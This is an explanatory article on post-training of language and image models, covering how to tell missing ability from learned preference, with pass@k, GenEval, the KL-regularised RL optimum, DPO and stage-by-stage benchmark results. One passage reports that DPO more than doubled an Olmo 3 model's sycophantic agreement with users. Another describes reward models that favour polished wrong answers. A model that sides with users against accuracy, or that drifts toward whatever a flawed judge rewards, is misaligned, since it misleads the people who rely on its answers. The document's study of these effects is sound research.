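# Separating capability deficits from preference misalignment in post-training results

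## What is the difference between missing ability and misdirected preference?

Developers first pre-train a language model or image generator by fitting it to a very large collection of text or captioned pictures. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the result into something people can use. A post-trained model can still give bad outputs, for two broad reasons. It has a capability deficit if it cannot produce a good output within a reasonable number of attempts, even with sensible prompting and a little extra training. Preference misalignment means that the model can produce the good output but its training favours a different one. A skill the model never acquired usually has to come from new data or further training, whereas a skill it has but doesn't use may need only a better prompt or a change in what the training rewards.

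A bad output rarely shows whether the model lacks an ability or has learned the wrong preference. Suppose someone asks a chat model to add 4,817 and 2,956, and it replies in two polite, well-written sentences that the total is 7,763. The right answer is 7,773, so the model missed a carry. It may be unable to carry, or it may carry reliably when it writes out the columns but have learned in post-training to answer briefly. It may also get this sum right nineteen times in twenty. The quality of the writing doesn't help distinguish these cases, because the model would write equally well in each.

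This problem also arises with image generators. A model asked for a cup to the left of an umbrella may produce an attractive, realistic picture with the cup on the right. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, gave this prompt to the open image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 32 times and got no correct picture. The cause is still unclear, because a model that cannot arrange objects would fail 32 times, and so would one that can arrange them but nearly always produces some other layout.

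### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of them. Researchers usually call the result the base model, which continues text fluently but isn't much of an assistant. The term can also usefully refer to the model before whichever training stage is under study.

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model practises on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. Next comes training on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. From these marks a second network, the reward model, learns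 to give every answer a score r. The usual assumption links scores to choices like this:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If one answer scores a point higher than another, people would pick it about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

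Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use the separate reward model. It uses the same pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get larger corrections.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. Labellers can prefer a polished wrong sum to a clumsy right one, and training will reinforce that preference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this problem. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method and replaced the reward model with a check. The model earns a fixed reward if its final answer matches the known solution, or if its text obeys an instruction such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", and nothing otherwise.

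Many current pipelines run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The Olmo 3 models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), are a useful example because their developers released the intermediate versions along with the final ones, so outsiders can compare the same model before and after each stage. The release also includes variants that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

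An image generator starts with a field of random noise, determined by a number called the seed. The network uses the noise and the prompt to compute a direction in which to shift the picture, and it repeats this until an image emerges, after 25 steps in Zhang and Liu's tests. Their procedure was deterministic, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image. Trying again means drawing another seed, so a model's success rate on a prompt is the share of seeds that produce a correct picture. Post-training changes which images the seeds produce.

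### GenEval, a test for pictures

Counting successes requires a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model. Checking sums is trivial. For pictures, much of the research relies on *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 short prompts covering six tasks. The prompts are built from templates filled in with everyday objects such as cups and umbrellas.

| Task | Prompts | What the image must contain |
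|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | One named object |
| Two objects | 99 | Two different named objects |
| Counting | 80 | Two, three or four of the same object |
| Colours | 94 | One object in a named colour |
| Position | 100 | One object above, below, left of or right of another |
| Attribute binding | 100 | Two objects, each in its own named colour |

GenEval uses an object detector to find the objects in an image and draw a box around each. To check position, it compares the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum gap between them. To check colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and passes the crop to a second model, which picks the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if it meets every part of the prompt, so a beautiful picture with the cup on the wrong side scores zero. GenEval therefore measures faithfulness, meaning how fully an image contains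 what its prompt asks for, rather than beauty.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. That agreement is decent, but GenEval can still misjudge any single image. Known problem cases include overlapping objects, objects with holes and simple clip art.

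In 2023 the best model tested got only 15% of position prompts right. Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 out of 1 overall without training the model, using a method that revises and rechecks images as it generates them. An overall score that high is a poor measure of individual skills. The result is also an early hint that a poor first attempt does not necessarily mean the model lacks the ability, since retries and checks can improve results substantially without changing its weights.

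### The 2021 definition

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) draw a useful distinction between missing ability and misdirected preference in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a study of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. They informally call a system misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to. They call a system that lacks the ability "just incompetent". The quotation marks around "chooses" are theirs, and they are sensible because it is unclear whether a model of this kind has intentions.

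An appendix turns this into conditions that an experimenter can test. A model counts as capable of a task X if either of the following holds:

- Someone can get it to do X by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than pre-training used, by editing its internals, or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities and adds no new ones.
- There is another task Y that the model could not do without doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

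The second route would apply to the wrong sum if the model did long multiplication correctly, because long multiplication involves carrying. But the inference depends on Y requiring X. A model might have memorised the products, or found them by a method nobody thought of.

For a bad output to count as misalignment, the model must be capable of producing the output the user wanted. It must also be able to tell when the user wants that output and when the user wants the one it gave. The cup example shows why the second condition is needed. An image model that scatters objects with no regard for the word "left" will put the cup on the left for some seeds, so it can produce the right picture, but it cannot tell a request for "left" from a request for "right". By Chen and colleagues' standard, that model lacks the ability to respond to the word and is not misaligned.

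These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If one prompt elicits a skill, the model has it, but a model may also have a skill that a hundred prompts failed to elicit. It is therefore far easier to show that a model is misaligned under this definition than to show that it lacks an ability. Chen and colleagues found Codex misaligned in an experiment with buggy code in the prompt, though they conceded in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

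### Counting successes with pass@k

Trying many times is the simplest way to look for a hidden ability, and the standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Running exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the m correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

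where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Say a model gets 5 of 32 samples right and the question is how it would do with 8 attempts. There are 10,518,300 ways to pick 8 samples from 32, and 2,220,075 of them use only the 27 failures. The fraction is 0.21, so pass@8 is about 0.79. A model that fails five times in six on the first try will usually succeed within eight.

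The formula that counts the possible sets of k samples drawn from the n gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k for any k up to n. Using the success rate of 5/32 directly gives 1 − (27/32)^8, or about 0.74, but this method's estimates are too low on average. Averaging the unbiased estimate over all prompts gives the benchmark's pass@k, which estimates the model's coverage, the share of prompts for which a correct output appears within k samples.

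pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer when it turns up. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts each, and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues took away the tests and kept the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%. Much of what the model could write was therefore out of reach for a user who had no way of checking it.

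### Five causes of a bad output

When researchers count successes and test parts of a task separately, they find at least five distinct causes of failure, so the two-way split between missing ability and misdirected preference is too coarse.

1. The model lacks a primitive, a single skill that the larger task needs. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, built a miniature case from two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end. The other adds three to the first digit, so that 2 becomes 5 and 8 wraps round to 1. Small language models that had practised only the first operation failed completely at the second, and at every task that mixed the two.

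2. The model has the parts but does not combine them. Qu also trained models on both operations, always separately. They did each one almost perfectly. Asked to chain them, for example to turn 70412 into 04127 and then into 34127, they solved none of 150 such problems in 64 attempts apiece.

3. The correct output is within reach but rare. On one programming problem, which asks for code to unscramble a string, the largest Codex model succeeded in about 0.5% of samples. A single attempt looks like plain inability, yet a hundred attempts would turn up a working program about 39% of the time.

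4. Training disfavours the correct output. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked how often the smaller Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the later stage with verifiable rewards did not undo it. The same model had gone along with users less than half as often one stage earlier, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the increase.

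5. The test is at fault. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy. GenEval's detector files toys under "teddy bear" and fails the picture. When Zhang and Liu rescored the images as teddy bears, every one passed.

A model that lacks a basic skill the task requires has a clear capability deficit. A failure caused by a faulty test is not a failure of the model. A model that has the required skills but does not combine them is harder to classify. It cannot do the task within the budget, so by definition it has a deficit, but training it on the individual skills would not help because it already has them.

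A model may be able to produce a correct answer but rarely do so, either because pre-training left such answers rare or because a later training stage made them less likely. Counting successes cannot distinguish these cases, since both can produce 2 correct answers in 100. Pre-training can make good outputs rare because the model learns to reproduce the mix of good and bad examples in its data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the minority of good programmers. More training with the right reward can fix this problem. If a training stage made the correct output less likely, more of the same training will probably make things worse. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the model with its earlier version or examining what the training rewarded.

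### Ability relative to a budget

The distinction depends on what a model "can" do, which is unclear without saying how much effort went into eliciting the behaviour. A language model gives some probability, however small, to almost every string of tokens, so it can literally write almost any answer to any question. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term "accessible support" for the narrower set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice.

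Drawing too few samples can hide an ability. If a model fails a prompt in all 32 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below 9%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all 32 about one time in five. In Zhang and Liu's study, the base model never solved 47 of the GenEval prompts in 32 samples. When they drew 128 samples for each, the model produced at least one correct picture for 28 of the 47. The success rates for the remaining 19 are below about 2.3%, at the same confidence, and no number of samples can bring that bound down to zero.

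Too large a budget can instead make lucky guesses look like ability. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, at least one of 128 blind guesses will be correct 72% of the time. Qu therefore recommends reading a sample of the successful answers to see whether the reasoning supports them.

Sampling settings are part of the budget too, because the same weights can look more or less able depending on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Temperature controls how random a language model's word choices are. Chen and colleagues found that a mid-sized Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with a hundred.

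Light training is the hardest part of the budget to define. The 2021 definition allows fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data" than pre-training used, which is a loose limit. Olmo 3 was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was then trained on another 100 billion, less than 2% as many, which Ettinger and colleagues selected to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge. By quantity alone, any skill the model learned from those 100 billion tokens would count as one it already had. Chen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the technique add no new abilities, but the dispute is about whether training added an ability or drew out an existing one.

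Stating the budget lets others check a claim of inability, though it does not resolve that dispute. The claim that a model cannot put a cup to the left of an umbrella is close to untestable until it specifies, for example, that the model produced no correct picture from 32 seeds, at 25 steps each, with the original prompt, no fine-tuning and GenEval's detector as judge. Another laboratory could then repeat the test, and could overturn the claim of inability if a 33rd seed produced a correct picture.

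## How far can post-training move a model from where it starts?

Suppose an image model puts the cup on the correct side of the umbrella for one seed in a thousand. Whether training can make correct placement the usual result depends on how rare it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than incorrect placement. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a short formula gives the best possible result and shows how these two factors trade off. Real training departs from the formula in several ways, some of which move a model much further than the formula implies.

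### The ideal result of training

For a given prompt, let p0(y) be the probability that the base model produces output y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

average of R(y) − β × KL(q, p0)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p0(y)) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model assigns more probability to outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

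Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, finds the best q in a few steps. Both terms are averages over the same outputs, so they combine into one:

−β × average of log[ q(y) / (p0(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The expression p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it a proper probability distribution:

q\*(y) = p0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(q, q\*). Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible q is q\*. This is the base model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. DPO targets the same optimum, since Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the definition of q\* for R.

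Comparing two outputs, a and b, removes Z and leaves a simple rule:

log[q\*(a)/q\*(b)] = log[p0(a)/p0(b)] + (R(a) − R(b))/β

The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the rule also holds for correct answers as a group against wrong answers as a group. This table shows how often the model would be correct after ideal training with these rewards.

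| Starting probability of a correct answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00003% | 0.2% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. A one-in-a-thousand answer then becomes the usual one, while an answer that starts at one in ten million reaches only 0.2%. Halving β raises that 0.2% to 98%. Li and Liu use the same rule to explain why benchmark scores can jump, since an apparently new skill may be an old, rare behaviour whose reward advantage now outweighs its low starting probability.

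### Two ways to leave a failure in place

Either term in the rule, the correct output's starting probability or the reward gap, can keep a bad output in place. If the correct output starts with almost no probability, the reward cannot raise it enough, and the model has a capability deficit relative to this kind of training. If the reward gap is zero, the odds don't change, however common the correct output was. For example, a reward that measures only how attractive a picture is may score a cup on the left and a cup on the right equally, so training on it would not change the layout.

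The result is worse when the gap is negative. Suppose a model gives a correct answer half the time, but the reward model scores a smoother wrong answer one point higher. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum would reduce the correct answer to about 1 in 22,000 responses. This is purely preference misalignment, because the model could already produce the correct answer and training almost eliminated it.

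Real judges fall in between. If a checker passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the average reward gap is 0.6. At β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer then rise about 400-fold instead of 22,000-fold, so one that starts at a probability of 0.1% reaches 29% instead of 96%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with such a noisy checker. Without a KL penalty, the outcome depends only on whether the checker passes correct or wrong answers more often, and the kind it passes more often takes over completely. With any KL penalty, training settles on a mixture of correct and wrong answers.

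### Successes that training never samples

The ideal formula covers every possible output, but a real training run uses only the outputs it samples. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, draws a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them about that prompt.

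If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a group of G samples contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With 24 samples and p = 0.01, about 79% of groups contain no success. At p = 0.001, 98% contain none, so only one group in 42 has a success to learn from, even though the formula for the final success rate gives 96%. If p is one in ten million, a run would need about 400,000 groups on that prompt to expect one with a success.

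The formula can allow a large improvement even when sampling rarely finds a success. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Invisible Leash?* that a model with no success in 8,192 samples has a true success rate below about 0.037%, with 95% confidence. At β = 0.1, ideal training could still raise a rate of 0.037% to 89%, but a group of 24 samples would contain no successes more than 99% of the time.

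*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) tested this on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. Training on them directly with GRPO brought little or no improvement. The paper proposes restating each problem in an easier format with the same underlying solution, so that some samples succeed and training can reinforce them.

Sampling correct answers during training isn't always enough for a model to learn a problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) looked at problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For some of them, the model sampled correct answers during training, but its success rate was still below 10% when performance on held-out problems had stopped improving. These problems had a nonzero starting probability of success and a reward that favoured the right answer, so neither term of the rule explains why the success rate stayed low.

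### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu build their account of post-training on the idealized formula. They call a gain *elicitation* if training makes behaviours within the model's accessible support more frequent, and *creation* if it brings new behaviours within practical reach. They describe four regimes:

| Regime | Where the wanted behaviour lies | What can produce it reliably |
|---|---|---|
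| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The base model already produces it under ordinary sampling | Fine-tuning or preference training |
| Tail reweighting | It appears only among many samples | A reward or filter that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It lies behind a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for partial progress, tools |
| Unsupported | The base model gives it no probability | New data, more pre-training or a different architecture |

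A tail and a barrier both show up as a low success rate, so distinguishing them takes some care. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in five. A complete solution then appears about once in ten million samples. But if something can check each step and save the correct ones, about 50 attempts at single steps are enough. The final answer is equally improbable in both cases, but the second procedure keeps partial progress, which is why Li and Liu count the result as creation rather than reweighting.

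In its strict form, the unsupported regime covers only outputs whose starting probability is exactly zero. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) adopts a theorem from earlier work by Wu and colleagues that reinforcement learning can never reach such outputs. Language models give almost every text some probability, so the theorem taken literally excludes almost nothing.

In practice, the regime depends on the budget. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, but there is no single agreed way to measure it. Their distinction is still useful because it changes what counts as evidence. A higher score after reinforcement learning shows that the model does something more often. To show that training created a capability, a researcher also has to show that the base model lacked it within a stated budget and identify what made it accessible.

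### What pre-training has to supply

If post-training mostly amplifies what is already there, then pre-training has to put enough probability on good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N = probability that p_data(y) / p_model(y) ≥ N

Here y is a response drawn from the data, p_data(y) is its probability in the data, and p_model(y) is its probability under the model. If the data contains a response 10% of the time and the model produces it 0.1% of the time, the ratio p_data(y)/p_model(y) is 100. The model fails to cover that response at N = 50 but covers it at N = 200. The profile is the share of responses that the model fails to cover, so low values are good, unlike coverage in the pass@k sense, where a high value means that the model solves many prompts.

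The first of two main results that Chen, Huang and colleagues prove is about best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for it to work. With roughly N samples, the shortfall in success is about Cov_N, measured against a model that does the task well. The pre-training data must also contain good answers. If good answers appear 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover 1% of responses at N = 100, then best-of-N with about 1,000 samples falls short by roughly 10 percentage points.

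Chen, Huang and colleagues also explain why next-token prediction can produce good coverage. For models that fit their training data as closely as possible, they prove a bound on the coverage profile that shrinks as the amount of data grows, shrinks further for larger N, and does not depend explicitly on response length. The usual training loss gives only a very weak guarantee, because it bounds the coverage profile by the KL divergence between data and model over whole responses, which generally grows with their length. Under this bound, even with a divergence of only 2, holding the shortfall to 10% could take exp(20), or about 485 million, samples. The proof of the better bound assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly, which no real language model achieves, although they also have weaker results without that assumption.

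In small experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

None of this proves that reinforcement learning needs the same coverage as best-of-N, and Chen, Huang and colleagues write that the minimal conditions for it are unclear. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gets closer to an answer for a simplified class of models. It distinguishes the number of answers that must be scored from the number the model must generate. With clever exploration, few answers need to be scored even when coverage is poor. But in the worst case, the number generated must grow with the largest factor by which the ideal trained model raises any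 response's probability, up to a ceiling of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.96, that factor is 960, close to the thousand samples the starting model would need on average to produce the answer by chance.

Foster and colleagues also prove that exploring step by step can reduce the work required. Under further assumptions, the model needs to give reasonable probability to each next token of a good answer, but not to the whole answer. This formal result resembles the ten-step example, in which saving correct steps cut the number of attempts from ten million to fifty.

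### Shared parameters

The formula adjusts the probability of each output for each prompt separately. A neural network can't do that, because the same weights produce every answer to every prompt. Training on one task can therefore change the starting probability of outputs on another.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model never produces a correct answer. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never sampled a correct path, and neither plain reinforcement learning nor three refinements meant for sparse rewards or hard problems improved its performance. All four methods worked on a graph with three short branches,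 which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the same algorithm but made half of the training problems easier, using graphs with five branches of five nodes. The model learned the hard graphs too, reaching around 85%. A model trained only on the easier graphs reached about 65% on the hard ones without ever earning a reward on them. This shouldn't happen according to the formula for a single prompt, but it makes sense if the easier graphs taught a search procedure that also works on larger ones.

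Practice on easier problems has to exercise the skill that the hard problems need. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never backtrack. Neither habit helped with the hard graphs. Spatial relations in image models may be another case of shared parameters, since every prompt containing "left of" trains the same weights.

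Training a model on one task can make it worse at another. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained copies of the same models with verifiable rewards for either mathematics or following instructions. Training on instructions made correct mathematical answers harder to find by sampling and made later training on mathematics less effective. Ideal training would not cause such losses, since Wu and colleagues prove that with a reward of 1 or 0 it can never lower pass@k for any k. Yet in their measurements, trained models lost more questions than they gained at large sampling budgets. This finding is central to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning.

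### A moving model and a weak penalty

The chance that a group of samples contains no successes depends on the model's current success rate, which changes during training. If early successes raise a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of groups of 24 with no successes falls from 79% to 8%, and learning speeds up. A model that begins with a few successes can therefore get past the sampling limit fairly quickly, while one that begins with none may never start learning.

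The KL penalty still ties the model to its reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes repeated GRPO updates against a fixed reference model and finds that, under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above the reference's. Some recipes also move the reference. ProRL, a long training run that Wu and colleagues examined, periodically resets it, so the penalty measures drift from a recent version of the model. In the ideal case, the gains from each round multiply, so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.05. Either would raise an answer's probability from one in ten million to 98%.

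In practice β is often so small that the penalty hardly limits the result. Prakash and Buvanesh give 0.001 as the current standard. At that value, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds by exp(1,000), a number with 435 digits, so the result is limited mainly by sampling and by what the network can learn. A weak penalty also magnifies small mistakes in the reward. At β = 0.001, an average gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds 22,000 times, as much as a gap of 1 does at β = 0.1. A slight preference for confident wording in the reward could outweigh every other difference between two answers.

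Post-training may also reduce the variety of a model's correct answers. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a near-zero penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal model would drop all wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, but can easily put nearly all its probability on a single correct answer. It predicts qualitatively that weakening the penalty pushes training toward fewer and fewer correct outputs. The model would succeed more often but lose variety that might have helped it on another problem.

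### Demonstrations and tools

Supervised fine-tuning can directly raise the probability of a good answer that the model hasn't found itself, as long as a person or a stronger model supplies it. The loss is largest when the answer is least likely. It is about 16 for an answer with a probability of one in ten million, and 0.1 for one with a probability of 90%.

Li and Liu object to the common view that fine-tuning only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. The effect of fine-tuning depends on where the demonstrations come from. A model fine-tuned on its own filtered successes is still limited by what it can sample, whereas a stronger model's solutions can contain steps that the weaker one would practically never produce. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On the Minerva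 benchmark, the base model solved 63% of questions within 256 attempts. Fine-tuning raised this to 67% and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%, though reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt.

Tools extend what a model can do in a different way. Lin and Xu prove this with a function whose output can't be predicted without running it. A model that can call the function gets the output every time, while a model working only in text has to guess, and would guess a 64-bit output correctly about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Tools also save space, because a few dozen tokens of code can check ten million numbers, while writing out each check in words would exceed any realistic length limit.

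The proof concerns the model and interpreter together, so it doesn't show that the weights have gained an ability. If a model improves after training with a code interpreter, part of the gain may come from the interpreter alone. For a fair comparison, the base model should have the same interpreter and number of attempts.

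## What does preference training change in language models?

Preference training teaches a model only which answers a judge prefers, so it might change how the model writes without changing what it can do. This would fit the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it style and format. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023 along with LIMA, a chat model they fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. LIMA's training used no preference comparisons, so testing the hypothesis for DPO and RLHF requires separate evidence.

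Much of the early evidence comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues' *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. On five of them, they also ran PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF, with a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives the results for UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset that worked best.

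| Skill | Llama 2, before any post-training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Instruction following and chat | – | 44.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 |

DPO raised truthfulness by 13 points and instruction following by 9, but reasoning by only 3 and coding by less than 1. Factuality stayed within a point of its starting value on all 14 datasets. The factuality score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whereas the truthfulness benchmark consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. If a model stops repeating misconceptions without learning new facts, the problem was probably at least partly one of preference.

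PPO beat DPO by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding across the five datasets. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on mathematical problems, and they suggest that this explains the gain in reasoning. If so, some of the improvement came from a change in habit rather than in ability. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 53% to 58%, but barely changed the chat score.

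### Results from newer models

These results are for one model from the Llama 2 generation, trained mostly on general chat data. Developers of newer open models have published scores for each training stage, and these show a less consistent pattern. The next table shows scores before and after DPO for the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, from Ettinger and colleagues, and for another open family, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Olmo's DPO stage follows supervised fine-tuning, while Apertus's follows reinforcement learning. The two teams also use different test settings, so only the changes in score are comparable.

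| Benchmark | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat, scored by a language model) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 20.6 → 32.7 | 25.9 → 59.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 85.8 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 89.8 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 39.7 → 44.6 | 45.8 → 52.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 84.1 → 83.7 | 88.8 → 89.1 | 69.1 → 71.1 | 75.2 → 66.7 |
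| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 72.0 → 77.2 |
| HumanEval or HumanEval+ (code) | 88.2 → 91.4 | 90.0 → 91.6 | 86.0 → 83.2 | 91.8 → 88.6 |

Chat is the only skill that improves in every column, but reasoning also improved a surprising amount in the Olmo models. Their MATH scores were already near the ceiling, but on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, DPO raised the 7B model from 57.6% to 62.7% and the 32B model from 66.2% to 70.7%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the gains were 7 and 6 points, where the standard deviation between runs is typically about 0.3. DPO also made both models worse at following checkable instructions, and they recovered only when the later stage rewarded that skill specifically.

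At 70B, some of the rise in Apertus's MMLU score probably isn't new knowledge. Reinforcement learning had lowered the score from 75.1 to 72.0 before DPO raised it to 77.2. With a thinking mode that lets the model reason before answering, the score was already 76.6 after reinforcement learning, and DPO added only 2 points. Evidently the model could already produce some answers by reasoning that it failed to give directly. DPO also cut the share of degenerate outputs at 70B from 10.6% to 3.3%, which could raise scores on many tests at once. The same explanation works less well for the 8B model, which gained about 4 points in either mode.

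Apertus's developers consulted 37 benchmarks while building the models and held out six. DPO raised the 70B model's average by 5.9 points on the benchmarks they consulted and by 0.7 on the held-out ones. The 8B model gained 5.5 and 2.4 points, respectively. Choosing training methods that scored well on the consulted benchmarks may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two groups contain different tasks and the held-out group has no chat tests. Still, the held-out results are the safer guide to how much preference training improved knowledge and reasoning.

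The token limit used in testing can also change which training stage appears to improve reasoning most. *Limite 1B* (2026) gives scores after each stage for a small reasoning model at context lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. On AIME 2026, DPO added 1.9 points at the shorter length and 9.5 at the longer one. The next stage, reinforcement learning, then added 4.0 points at the shorter length and lost 2.7 at the longer one. DPO may have made the model's solutions longer, so that the shorter limit cut some of them off, but the two sets of runs also differed in how many requests the system handled at once.

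Later training can undo gains in chat. In Olmo 3 32B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning (RL) and back to 69.1 after a longer RL run. *Rufus-Air*, a 2026 post-training recipe, puts RLHF last to shape open-ended quality where no hard check exists.

### Form and reasoning in supervised training

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about supervised fine-tuning, where researchers can count errors of form and errors of reasoning separately. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples, then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of two Llama 3 models by type of mistake. One answer could contain several types.

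Formatting errors on mathematics and multi-step questions levelled off after about 100 training examples. Reasoning errors kept falling at 1,000 examples and again with the full training set, which held 7,500 examples for mathematics. Accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples and didn't level off early, which contradicts the claim that a few examples are enough to saturate a task. This doesn't show that the model learned new reasoning, since more examples might also make an existing skill more reliable.

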